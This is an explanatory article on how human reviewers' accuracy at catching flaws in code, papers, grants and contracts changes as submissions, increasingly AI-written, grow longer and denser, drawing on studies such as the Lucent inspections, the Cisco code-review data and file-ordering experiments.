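# How reviewer accuracy changes as AI-generated proposals grow longer and denser

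## What reviewers do and how their accuracy is measured

A reviewer reads someone else's work and decides whether it goes ahead before anyone relies on it. Software teams, scientific journals, research funders and law offices depend on review, and AI systems now write some of the work they review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a growing bottleneck, because AI assistants increase the volume of code while people still do most of the reading.

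A programmer with one hour to review an AI-written pull request of 800 lines has four and a half seconds per line, including the time needed to work out what the change is for. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before they are added to the main codebase. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, counted a review as rushed if it went faster than 200 lines an hour, a quarter of this programmer's speed. If the programmer approves the pull request, the questions are how likely it is that a flaw got through, meaning an error the review should have caught, and whether that would have been less likely with 200 lines or with 800 simpler ones. The same questions apply to any proposal, which here means any work submitted for approval, such as a research paper or a contract.

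### Four kinds of review

Code review began as a formal meeting. In the inspections that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in 1976, a trained moderator led a small team through the code with checklists, and the team recorded each defect. Most teams now review code on a web page. The author opens a pull request, automated tests run, a reviewer comments beside the changed lines and the author revises. The reviewer then accepts the change, rejects it or asks for rework, the three outcomes that *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists. Teams also use review to enforce coding standards, train newer colleagues and spread knowledge of the system, so a review that finds no defect may still be useful. Successful open-source projects tend to keep changes small. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, studied six large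 ones and found that the median reviewed change was between 11 and 32 lines, depending on the project.

Journal reviewers get much longer texts. An editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who judge whether the methods are sound and the evidence supports the claims, and the editor then decides whether to publish it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) assembled 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers' main text averaged 8,820 words, the median paper also came with 18 code files, and human reviews averaged 8.8 separate criticisms each.

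Grant reviewers judge work before it is done. They assess whether the question matters and whether the team could answer it with the proposed plan and budget. A panel then ranks the applications, which compete for a fixed amount of money. A good application can therefore be rejected without anyone misjudging it, so it is harder to tell whether a rejection was correct than it is in code review.

A lawyer reviews a contract on behalf of one party, so what counts as a flaw depends on which party that is. The lawyer looks for terms that hurt the client, missing protections and clauses that contradict each other.

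### Length and density

Length is how much a reviewer has to read, and density is how many claims, conditions or links between parts a text contains for its length. They often increase together but place different demands on the reviewer.

A pull request that renames one function everywhere it occurs can reach 800 lines, but it is not dense, because the reviewer has one idea to check and then looks for exceptions. A contract clause can become denser with little added length. For example, "The supplier pays for late delivery" might become "The supplier pays for late delivery, up to the cap in Schedule 2, unless clause 14 applies or the buyer gave no notice under clause 9." The second version is still one sentence and barely changes the page count, but nobody can approve it without consulting three other passages.

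### Catching flaws and sparing sound work

The detection rate is the share of flaws that a reviewer reports. If a proposal contains ten flaws and the reviewer reports seven, the detection rate is 70%. When the reviewer only accepts or rejects each proposal, the equivalent is the share of flawed proposals that the reviewer rejects.

On its own this number is easy to max out. Imagine 100 pull requests, 20 with a serious defect and 80 without, and a reviewer who rejects them all:

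| | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| **20 flawed** | 20 | 0 |
| **80 sound** | 80 | 0 |

The verdicts carry no information, because the reviewer treated the sound work in the bottom row exactly like the flawed work in the top row. A false alarm is a reported flaw that isn't real, or the rejection of sound work. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer objects to, and here both it and the detection rate are 100%. The share of correct verdicts can also mislead, since a colleague who approved all 100 items unread would be right 80% of the time.

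Youden's index, named after the statistician W. J. Youden, combines the two rates by subtraction:

*J* = detection rate − false alarm rate

A reviewer who rejects everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, one who approves everything scores 0 − 0 = 0, and a perfect reviewer scores 1. Suppose reviewer A rejects 14 of the 20 flawed pull requests and 8 of the 80 sound ones, while reviewer B rejects 18 and 40. A's index is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, and B's is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. A is better at telling flawed work from sound work, even though B catches more of the flawed pull requests.

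The index does have a blind spot. A third reviewer, C, who rejects 9 flawed pull requests and 4 sound ones, scores 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, the same as B, though B objects to more than half of everything and C to about an eighth. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study people looking for faint signals, separates the two things that differ here. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to people checking AI drafts, as part of a test that they are developing commercially. Write *z* for the function that turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. Then:

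*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Sensitivity (*d′*) is the ability to tell flawed proposals from sound ones, and the criterion (*c*) is how much evidence a reviewer wants before objecting. Reviewer A has *d′* = 1.81 and *c* = 0.38. Reviewer B has *d′* = 1.28 and *c* = −0.64, where the negative sign means that B is quick to object. The distinction matters because an AI tool that assists a reviewer may shift the criterion without changing accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures of performance and reliance do not reveal this shift.

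How readily a reviewer should object depends on how common flaws are and how serious each kind of mistake is. Under the rule that Peh and colleagues give, the reviewer should object once the evidence is β times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one. Here β is the ratio of sound items to flawed ones, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes in a sound item to those in a flawed one. With 80 sound pull requests, 20 flawed ones and equal stakes, β is 4, so the reviewer needs fairly strong evidence to object. Youden's index peaks at β = 1, so anyone who ranks reviewers by it on this set implicitly assumes that the stakes in a flawed pull request are four times those in a sound one. That ratio may be too low for a payment system and far too high for a typo on an internal page.

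The false alarm rate is also harder to measure for long proposals. The 100 pull requests came as countable units, but a reviewer could object to almost anything in a 40-page plan, so nobody can count the sound things the reviewer passed over. Radiologists have the same problem. *Freely available artificial intelligence for pelvic lymph node metastases in PSMA PET-CT*, which compares software with doctors reading cancer scans, reports no rate of correctly ignored spots because no one can count the harmless spots that no reader marked. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the text into units in advance, such as sentences or functions, and scoring each one. They can also report the share of a reviewer's objections that were correct. This share indicates how far to trust an objection, but unlike the false alarm rate, it doesn't measure how much sound text escaped objection.

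### Where the count of flaws comes from

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many flaws are present, and the most direct way to know is to plant them. They take work they believe to be sound, insert errors and see how many the reviewers report, as the medical journal *BMJ* did with its own referees. Peh and colleagues use a computer program to insert errors into an AI's draft after the model has replied, because the model refused every time they instructed it to state a falsehood. They also place true but surprising statements beside the errors because, they write, a test that scored only the errors "rewards suspicion".

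This method depends on the planted errors being real errors and the surrounding text being sound. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five collections of expert-checked solutions, some sound and some flawed, for research on how people and weaker models can oversee stronger ones. Their work shows how hard it is to be sure where the errors are. For one collection they gathered 648 programming solutions, each with an AI-written explanation that reached the right verdict on whether the code worked. Programmers who read the explanations still found problems in 323 of them. A careful reviewer who reports an unplanted error like these is marked as raising a false alarm. For another collection, two doctors reviewed 2,383 sentences of AI-written argument about surgery. Both objected to 598 sentences and only one of them to a further 479, so they agreed on just over half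 of the sentences that either found wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also point out that most research on AI oversight checks only whether a judge's final verdict is right. A reviewer can reject a flawed proposal over something harmless and miss the real error, which will matter when the next proposal has no such harmless oddity. Scoring the reason as well as the verdict solves this problem but requires more expert labour. People who expect errors may also read differently. Partway through the work on medical questions, the researchers told their clinicians that the AI did poorly on the set. One clinician's agreement with the AI's answers fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, though the others' hardly changed. Studies that plant flaws may therefore overstate accuracy in everyday review, where reviewers haven't been told to expect an error.

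The older method in software is to count the defects that reviewers log. Fagan's inspections produced such counts, as did the Cisco data on review speed, which covered about 2,500 reviews. Analysts often divide these counts by size to get defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines reviewed. Readers often confuse density with the detection rate, which is the share of the defects present that reviewers find. Suppose a reviewer logs 8 defects in a 200-line change and 12 in an 800-line change. Density drops from 40 per thousand lines to 15, which looks as if the reviewer paid far less attention to the larger change. If the small change contained 10 defects and the large one 15, the detection rate was 80% both times. If the large one contained 40, the rate fell to 30%. The log would be the same in either case, and outside planted-flaw studies nobody knows which case applies,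 because the number of defects present is unknown.

One way to measure accuracy is to check which approved changes later needed fixing. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, judged reviews at Mozilla by the bugs that researchers later traced to the reviewed changes. This counts errors that did get through, but the tracing is unreliable. The standard method takes the lines that a fix deleted and identifies whichever change last touched them, so it finds nothing when a fix only adds lines, such as a missing check. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested it on 200 fixes to the Linux kernel for which developers had recorded the change that introduced the bug. Roughly half the changes it identified had not introduced the bug (precision 0.49), and it missed about four in ten of those that had (recall 0.60).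 Their own AI agent reached 0.78 and 0.76, so newer studies can do better, but most published results rely on the old method or close variants.

Better tracing would still not show whether weak review caused the defects. Krutauz and colleagues analysed Qt, a software toolkit, and Google's Chrome browser, and found that statistical models predicted defects after release about as well without any information on review as with it. Review measures had no direct link to those defects. Changes that nobody discussed were concentrated in code with a long record of earlier defects, and that code went on to produce more. Counting later fixes also misses bugs that no user ever hits. It misses false alarms too, because code that a reviewer wrongly rejected never ships.

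Comment counts are the easiest measure to collect and the least closely tied to accuracy. Rigby and colleagues counted an "issue" each time a reviewer inserted a remark into the quoted code, and they warn that the total includes questions and the reviewer's own misunderstandings. Style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent make up most review comments, according to research cited in *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection with AI agents. An approval with no written comment is even harder to interpret, because it may follow an hour of careful reading or none at all. On the mailing lists that Rigby and colleagues studied, someone who read a change and found nothing wrong left no record of the review, and one Apache and Subversion policy treated a lack of replies as approval.

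Journals and conferences rarely have anything like a bug tracker, so researchers there often measure whether reviewers agree. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two committees each. The committees reached opposite decisions on 23.0% of them, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would disagree on about 35%. Because few papers were accepted, the 23.0% disagreement meant that each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, since two reviewers who approved everything without reading it would always agree.

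Comparing the criticisms themselves is more informative. In the *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points the first had raised. Specialists in the field judged 92.3% of the criticisms from each paper's top-rated reviewer to be correct, and 79.1% of those from the lowest-rated, so each reviewer left out many correct criticisms. If a second reviewer were as likely to raise a point the first had missed as one the first had made, 25.8% would be a rough estimate of the second reviewer's detection rate. That estimate could be too high because everyone spots the glaring problems, or too low because editors pick reviewers for their different expertise and reviewers don't mention every minor fault they notice.

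## Review time that does not keep up with length

A reviewer who receives a change four times as long as usual rarely spends four times as long reading it, so each line usually gets less time and the reviewer is more likely to miss a defect on it. Tiredness and difficult code can make this worse, but even a rested reviewer with easy code and a fixed hour would miss a larger share of the defects in a longer change.

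### What one hour can find

A formula from search theory, the mathematics that naval analysts developed for hunting submarines, gives a feel for how large the effect could be. Suppose a reviewer has *T* hours for *n* lines and looks around the text at random. At any moment, every defect not yet found has the same small chance of coming into view, and the chance shrinks as the text grows because there are more places to look. Over a short time d*t* it equals *k* d*t*/*n*, where *k* stands for how quickly the reviewer can examine lines. The chance that a defect escapes for the whole review is then exp(−*kT*/*n*), so the detection rate is

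*p* = 1 − exp(−*kT*/*n*)

Length affects the detection rate only through *T*/*n*, the review time per line. The rate stays constant if review time grows in proportion to length and falls if it grows more slowly.

To put numbers in, assume that the reviewer finds half the defects at a review rate of 200 lines an hour, which is close to what programmers managed in the training data described below. That makes *k* about 139 lines an hour (200 times the natural logarithm of 2). Now let the code contain 20 defects per thousand lines, and give the reviewer one hour whatever the length:

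| Lines | Defects present | Detection rate | Defects found | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 8 | 29% | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 800 | 16 | 16% | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 8% | 2.7 | 29.3 |

The figures in the table are hypothetical. The reviewer of 1,600 lines logs more defects than the reviewer of 200 lines but also misses almost fifteen times as many. A manager who looked only at the defect log would conclude that the longest submission had received the best review. Under these assumptions, a reviewer can never find more than 2.8 defects in an hour, however much code the author submits.

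Even if review time is not fixed at an hour, detection falls as length increases unless the time grows in proportion. Two hours for the 800 lines would bring detection up to 29%, and it would take four to get back to 50%. Each extra hour on the same text also adds less. On 200 lines, a reviewer finds half of what is left in each further hour, so detection goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, and reaching 90% takes about three hours and twenty minutes, or 60 lines an hour.

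The model assumes that reviewers search at random. Real reviewers do not, but this makes a fairly small difference. A reviewer who read carefully at 200 lines an hour and stopped after one hour would cover a quarter of the 800 lines and find half the defects there, or 12.5% of the total, compared with 16% for the random searcher. A more serious simplification is that the model treats every defect as equally hard to find. Reviewers will catch glaring defects at almost any speed, and an extra hour won't reveal defects that require knowledge they lack. With a realistic mixture of easy and hard defects, detection would depend less on time than the table suggests. The model also does not account for false alarms.

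### Preparation time at Lucent

*Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) provides some of the best data on whether reading time lags behind length. It analysed 340 reviews at a centre in Nuremberg where the telecoms company Lucent developed optical networking equipment. The reviews covered 145 specifications, 94 designs and 101 pieces of code. Reviewers first read the material alone, which the company logged as preparation effort, and then met to record defects.

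The proposals reviewed at Lucent were long, with a median of 24 pages for specifications and 1,450 lines for code, not counting comments. The median code review took eight person-hours, and the most common number of reviewers was three. Even if three reviewers had split those hours evenly and spent them all reading, with no meeting, each would have read about 540 lines an hour. Combining medians is crude, but it puts the usual rate at Lucent well above 200 lines an hour.

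The researchers fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions in which size can affect the number of defects found in two ways. A bigger document may contain more defects, and it may also lead reviewers to prepare for longer and so find more of them. The coefficients are standardised, so a value of 0.5 means that when the cause rises by one standard deviation, the result rises by half a standard deviation on average, with the other cause held constant.

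| | Size to preparation effort | Preparation effort to defects found | Size to defects found, directly | Total effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specifications** | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| **Designs** | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| **Code** | 0.287 | 0.56 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.29 |

Preparation effort mattered more than size for all three kinds of document, although for designs the total effect of size came very close. The coefficients in the left-hand column are the most relevant to reading time. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in effort associated with size, which is about 3% for specifications, 24% for designs and 8% for code. The time reviewers spent on a specification therefore had almost nothing to do with its length. Because specifications are prose, they are the closest documents in this literature to the plans and grant applications that AI systems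 now write.

The table's 0.287 is a standardised coefficient, so it does not by itself show how fast preparation time grows with code size. The researchers expected curves of the form effort = α × size^β, with β below 1, and took logarithms of both sides to fit them. The standardised coefficient is β multiplied by the spread of log size and divided by the spread of log effort. If the two spreads were equal, β would be 0.287, and doubling the code would raise preparation time by 22%. If log effort had twice the spread of log size, β would be 0.57, and doubling the code would raise preparation time by almost half. A low coefficient may mean that time responds weakly to length, or only that it varies a great deal for other reasons, such as who was available that week.

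Laitenberger and colleagues provide better evidence that review time lags behind length. They found ceiling effects in every relationship they examined. Effort rose with size up to a point and then levelled off, and defects found levelled off as effort rose. They attribute the plateau in effort to fatigue because, from what they knew of the company's process, a cap on the number of reviewers was unlikely. But they did not measure fatigue, and a reviewer with limited time would produce the same plateau without being tired.

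The paper gives a simple explanation for the second ceiling. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding a given defect, independently of the others, two reviewers have a 64% chance between them and three have 78%. This is the random-search formula with more people in place of more hours. The Lucent data could not show whether adding people or adding hours helps more, because total preparation effort combines them. Effort per reviewer was still strongly linked with defects, at 0.70 for specifications, 0.64 for designs and 0.52 for code.

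Some of that link may exist because defects lengthen preparation, since a reviewer who keeps finding them has to write each one down and has a reason to keep looking. The company's count also mixes major and minor defects, and nobody knows how many were present. The Lucent study therefore supports the claim that review time doesn't keep up with document length, but it can't show how this affects the detection rate.

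### Slower reading and the share of defects found

That requires a record of the defects that reviewers miss. The Personal Software Process, a training course for working programmers, provides one. Students write a series of small programs, time each step, review their own designs and code, and log every defect, including those found later in compiling and testing. These later finds give a rough count of what each review missed. Some defects never surface in a short exercise, so the count is too low and the resulting detection rates are somewhat too high.

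*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used two sets of these records, covering 371 and 246 programs. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two-thirds of design defects and more than half of code defects. Review rate was still a significant factor after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for programmer ability.

The difference between slow and fast reviews is smaller than those figures might suggest. In *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, an earlier dissertation on the same kind of data, Paulk (2005) found that code reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower removed 52% to 55% of the defects, depending on the programming language and the treatment of outliers, while faster ones removed 42% to 44%. For designs the ranges were 57% to 67% and 48% to 50%, and the difference was statistically significant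 for programs in C but not for those in C++. Paulk found no clear cut-off at which performance jumped. Performance declines gradually as reviews get faster, and the limit of 200 lines an hour, above which Krutauz and colleagues called a review rushed, is a convention.

In Paulk's regressions, slowing down from 400 lines an hour to 200 went with a gain of about 5 to 10 percentage points in the detection rate for code, while the random-search model predicts a gain of 21. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much detection depends on speed, at least for short programs that reviewers wrote themselves. Authors already know what each line is for, so a quick pass may be more useful to them than to a stranger, and they also have blind spots that rereading doesn't remove. Both would make speed matter less. People who review an AI system's code didn't write it, so they might miss more by hurrying,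 but these data can't settle that.

Program size had no significant effect on the detection rate once Paulk's regressions included the review rate. This fits the model, in which length lowers detection only by reducing the time per line. But course exercises vary little in length, so the data would not have revealed an extra drop in detection that began at 2,000 lines.

Results from team inspections in industry are less consistent. In a pilot project with 15 modules, slower work went with higher detection in three of the four kinds of review that Paulk compared. But in 162 formal code inspections at an organisation with the highest rating for disciplined software processes, speed had no significant effect. Inspections that exceeded the recommended 250 lines an hour removed 72% of the defects, against 61% for the others, a gap that could be chance. Paulk suggests that the project had so many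 other quality controls that a lapse in one hardly mattered. Another possibility is that the inspectors slowed down for code in which defects were hard to find. If so, a simple comparison of fast and slow reviews would hide the benefit of taking more time, and the same problem affects every study in which reviewers set their own pace.

### The Cisco study

Most programmers who have heard that a pull request should stay under 400 lines got that advice, directly or indirectly, from one study. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers at the networking company Cisco reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product, and researchers collected data from 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, a summary published by AgileConnection, recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines at once, with 400 as the absolute maximum. It also recommends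 reading no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour and expecting to find about 15 defects an hour.

The study had a commercial purpose. The developers used Code Collaborator, a review tool made by Smart Bear Software. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, wrote the book that reported the results, and Dr. Dobb's interviewed him about it. The company, now called SmartBear, presents the study as a customer success story. These ties are a reason to examine the analysis closely but not to dismiss it, since the advice to keep reviews small would apply with any tool.

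The main evidence is a chart of defect density against the number of lines under review. Density is high for small changes and drops steeply beyond about 200 lines. The summary treats density as a measure of effectiveness and concludes that reviewers do worse as changes get longer.

But the number of lines appears on both axes, as *n* on the horizontal axis and as defects found divided by *n* on the vertical. Suppose that every review lasts an hour and finds 15 defects. Density is then 75 per thousand lines for a 200-line change, 37.5 for 400 lines and about 19 for 800. The curve falls steeply and then flattens, much like the one in the study, even though every review takes the same time and finds the same number of defects. It also has no natural boundary at 200 lines or anywhere else. Laitenberger and colleagues had given the same warning about an earlier study of code inspections, which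 they noted had "used the size variable on both sides of the equation."

The assumption that reviewers find defects at a steady rate comes from the Cisco study. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a critical reading of the full chapter, Smart Bear reported that reviewers found a constant number of defects per hour across reviews, and that 94% of reviews had a rate below 20 an hour regardless of size.

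The researchers also saw no clear relation between the size of a change and the number of lines per hour at which people reviewed it, which complicates the objection. If speed had been completely unrelated to size, review time would have grown in proportion to length, and 15 defects an hour would have produced a flat curve, with the same defect density at every size. A steady hourly yield therefore explains the size chart only if people tended to review long changes faster. A moderate tendency of this kind could have gone unnoticed, because review speeds varied so much, even between people reading the same code.

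Small changes also distort the chart because defects come in whole numbers. One defect is a density of 50 per thousand lines in a 20-line change but only 1 per thousand in a 1,000-line change, so the very high points can come only from small reviews. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* (2026), a post about a software firm's own projects, quotes the chapter as saying that no review of more than 250 lines exceeded 37 defects per thousand. To exceed that density, a reviewer would have to find ten defects in a 250-line change but only one in a 20-line change.

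The companion chart, which plots defect density against review speed, has the same fault to a greater degree. Defects per line equal defects per hour divided by lines per hour. With a steady yield of 15 defects an hour, the study's average density of 32 per thousand lines corresponds to a speed of about 470 lines an hour, so every slower reviewer must come out above average and every faster one below. The study reports that reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour were above average, and that beyond 450 lines an hour density was below average in 87% of cases, which is almost exactly where arithmetic alone would put the dividing line. The advice to stop after an hour also comes partly from division. The summary divides its limit of 400 lines by a top speed of 400 lines an hour, then cites other research on concentration.

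The defect data were also limited. Smart Bear did not trust its defect log, so it read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. It found no defects in 61% of them. A density of zero could mean that the code was clean or that the reviewer was inattentive. The same uncertainty applies to the study's finding that reviews with explanatory notes from the code's author turned up very few defects.

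The hourly yield is still usable, though more as a rough upper limit than a constant. The 94% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a review that finds nothing is below 20 defects an hour at any speed. But a limit is enough for the argument. If reviewers can find only a limited number of defects in an hour, and do not add hours in proportion to length, then the share they find must fall as the number present rises. Longer changes presumably contain more defects, though not always in proportion. Laitenberger and colleagues cite several studies in which larger pieces of software had fewer defects per line, which would make the fall smaller. The thresholds of 200 and 400 lines are usable only as sensible habits. The results of Kemerer and Paulk are unaffected, because the share of defects found is not calculated from a line count.

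### Files, comments and days

Larger collections of reviews could show the effect at the lengths where it should be worst. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reports that at Microsoft the share of comments that code authors considered useful fell as the number of files in a review rose, although the decline became noticeable only at 20 files or more. This measure avoids the Cisco problem because it divides useful comments by all comments, not by lines.

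The share of useful comments does not measure how many defects reviewers catch. A reviewer who skims 40 files and leaves one good comment scores 100%, however many defects remain. Only about 15% of comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Comments were also much more useful when reviewers knew the code. Code authors found 33% of a reviewer's comments useful the first time the reviewer worked on a part of the system, and about 67% by the third review. A change that touches many files is more likely to include code the reviewer has never seen, so some of the decline may be due to unfamiliarity rather than a shortage of time.

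Czerwonka and colleagues cite a survey in which developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes. At 200 lines an hour, a developer would cover 1,200 lines a week, which is less than the median size of the code examined in a single review at Lucent.

*Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development* (2018) addresses review time more directly, using 8,329 reviews by 201 developers building an operating system for routers and switches at four sites. Changes of 601 to 800 lines took only twice as long to get through review as changes of 61 to 80 lines. However, the study measured days from submission to last approval, and most of that time is waiting. If a short change and a long one both wait until Thursday for a reviewer, they look much the same in such data.

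The same difficulty affects *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022), which examined 845,316 pull requests from popular open-source projects and found no relation between their size and the time until they were merged. Queues, time zones and other commitments probably affect merge time much more than reading does, so the result is not good evidence that reviewers give 1,000 lines no more attention than 10. Neither study measures reading time, though both results are compatible with it lagging behind length.

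The 2018 study also found that comments per 100 lines fell as changes grew, levelling off beyond about 600 lines. The Cisco problem recurs here and is severe, because the researchers counted votes as comments. One reviewer's silent approval therefore adds 10 comments per 100 lines to a 10-line change but only 0.14 to a 700-line change.

A smaller proportion of the invited reviewers took part when changes were large, with the main drop above 600 lines. The researchers suspect that long changes intimidate people, who get little credit for the hours a proper review would take. If so, total reading time may not grow with length, because each reviewer hurries and fewer take part. But the project's software automatically invited whoever had last edited the affected files. A change that touches more files can lead to more invitations, many to people with no particular interest in it, which would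 lower the proportion who respond even if the number of reviewers did not fall.

### Figures without a study

None of this research gives detection rates by length for ordinary pull requests, although such figures circulate widely. Octopus' *AI Made Your PRs 33% Bigger. Reviews Got Worse*, a post from a company that sells automated code review, states that reviewers catch 87% of bugs in pull requests under 100 lines and only 28% in those over 1,000. It cites no study, and no primary source has turned up. Nijat's *Why Large Pull Requests Are Killing Your Code Quality in 2026*, written for another vendor, reports that detection was 70% lower above 1,000 lines. It attributes this to an analysis of more than 50,000 pull requests that it does not identify. A fall from 87% to 28% is a relative drop of 68%, so the two claims may share an origin.

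With one hour per review, the random-search model gives detection rates of 75% for 100 lines and 13% for 1,000, so the posts' figures could be right. But calculating a detection rate requires a count of the bugs present, and neither post gives a source for that count. The figures are therefore no better as evidence than the worked example, which at least states its assumptions.

The Cisco chart has come back into use in the same debate. The post on one firm's AI-assisted work compared two similar projects, one from before heavy use of AI and one in which an AI system wrote essentially all the code. The median pull request grew from 66 lines to 210. According to the post's title, the firm also catches fewer bugs now, but the author measured only the sizes and inferred the drop in bugs caught from Smart Bear's advice.

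The inference may well be right, but it depends on how long reviewers at the firm spent on the longer pull requests, which the post doesn't report. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on 66 lines reads about 200 lines an hour and, under the model's earlier assumptions, finds half the defects. If the same reviewer spent 20 minutes on 210 lines, they would find about 20%. They would need 63 minutes to keep detection at 50%.

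## Falling attention from the first part to the last

Time per line is an average, and reviewers do not spread their time evenly. GitHub and similar tools list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. If their attention drops as they go, they are more likely to miss a flaw in the last file than the same flaw in the first, even when they spend a sensible amount of time on the whole review. Psychologists use the term attention decrement for the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence and to remember them less well.

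### Comments from the top of the list to the bottom

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) looked for this drop in attention in 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 of them had any review comment from a person. In pull requests with two to ten files, the first files received the most comments and the last files the fewest. The correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.203, or −0.152 for pull requests as first submitted.

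Test files tend to come late in an alphabetical list, and reviewers comment on them less wherever they appear. The researchers adjusted for this, for the number of lines added and deleted, and for the number of people commenting, and later files still received fewer comments. They also counted only the first comment in each thread, so one long argument would not inflate a file's total. Reviewers sometimes point out a repeated mistake once and expect the author to fix the other instances, which would also give early files more comments, but only 8 of the 100 pull requests the researchers read contained such a comment.

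Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, found a weaker correlation of −0.121 in 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool made by JetBrains, so the pattern is not limited to open-source volunteers. But comments are a poor measure of defects found, and reviewers could be detecting defects equally well in every file despite weak correlations like these.

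### Two bugs that swapped places

Fregnan and colleagues tested detection directly by asking 106 developers to review a change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, on a web page that resembled an ordinary review tool. The first and last files each contained one planted bug, and the two bugs were unrelated. The researchers did not tell the developers about the bugs beforehand, and they swapped the two files for about half of them. Because each file appeared in both positions, the files' content cannot explain a difference in detection between the first position and the last.

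One bug, which the researchers call the corner-case defect, was in a function that calculates a shop's discounts. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other bug was a missing "break", the word that normally ends each case in a list of alternatives in Java. Without it, the program continued into the next case and doubled an already adjusted British shipping charge.

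| | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corner case** | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2.75 |
| **Missing break** | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 1.44 |

The paper's main result is that developers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner-case defect when it came last than when it came first. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't, which is 34/22, or 1.55, for the first position and 18/32, or 0.56, for the last. The share of developers who found it fell by 41%, from 61% to 36%. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, misreport this as bugs in the first file being "64% more likely" to be detected. They confuse odds with probability, turn a 64% decrease into a 64% increase, and apply a result about one defect to bugs in general. In the experiment, developers were 69%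 more likely to find the corner-case defect when it came first, and 21% more likely to find the missing break.

The difference for the missing break was not statistically significant (p = 0.346), and Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this defect takes less mental effort to find. A reviewer can recognise a missing break as a familiar pattern without understanding what the code is for. One developer who found it reported checking every such list out of habit. To find the corner-case defect, a reviewer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does and notice that the two disagree. Difficulty alone can't explain the different effects of position, because the defects were about equally hard to find (52 and 50 reviewers found them). If the researchers are right, a late position most reduces detection of flaws that require understanding, which automated checks for bad patterns are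 also least likely to catch.

But the experiment is too small to show that the two defects really differed, so it is only weak evidence that position matters for some kinds of flaw and not others. The 95% confidence interval for the missing break's odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3.1, which includes the 2.75 measured for the corner case, and a gap this large between the two ratios could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.25). Pooling the defects gives good evidence that position matters. Every developer had one bug at the top and one at the bottom, and 34 developers found only the top one while 16 found only the bottom one. Overall, they found 57% of the bugs in first position and 40% of those in last, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.01).

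The first file was visible on developers' screens for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. The first file is already on screen while a reviewer works out what the change is about, so visible time is not the same as reading time. Most developers did not notice the effect of file position, and 72.6% told the researchers it had not influenced their chances of finding the corner-case defect.

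These results came from a change of roughly 250 lines, well within the usual advice on size. The researchers expected a stronger effect in longer changes but kept theirs short so that fewer participants would give up. It is not known how much lower detection falls by the twentieth file of an AI-written pull request.

### Later bug fixes in 330,343 pull requests

Rahman and colleagues used project histories to study how a file's position relates to missed bugs. They collected 330,343 merged pull requests with at least two files, from 182 open-source projects in five programming languages. For each file, they looked at the next pull request that changed it. If a commit there touched the file and had a message containing a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error", they recorded a latent bug, which the earlier review had presumably missed. By this measure, 56.7% of files at position 1 had a latent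 bug, compared with 61.5% at position 30.

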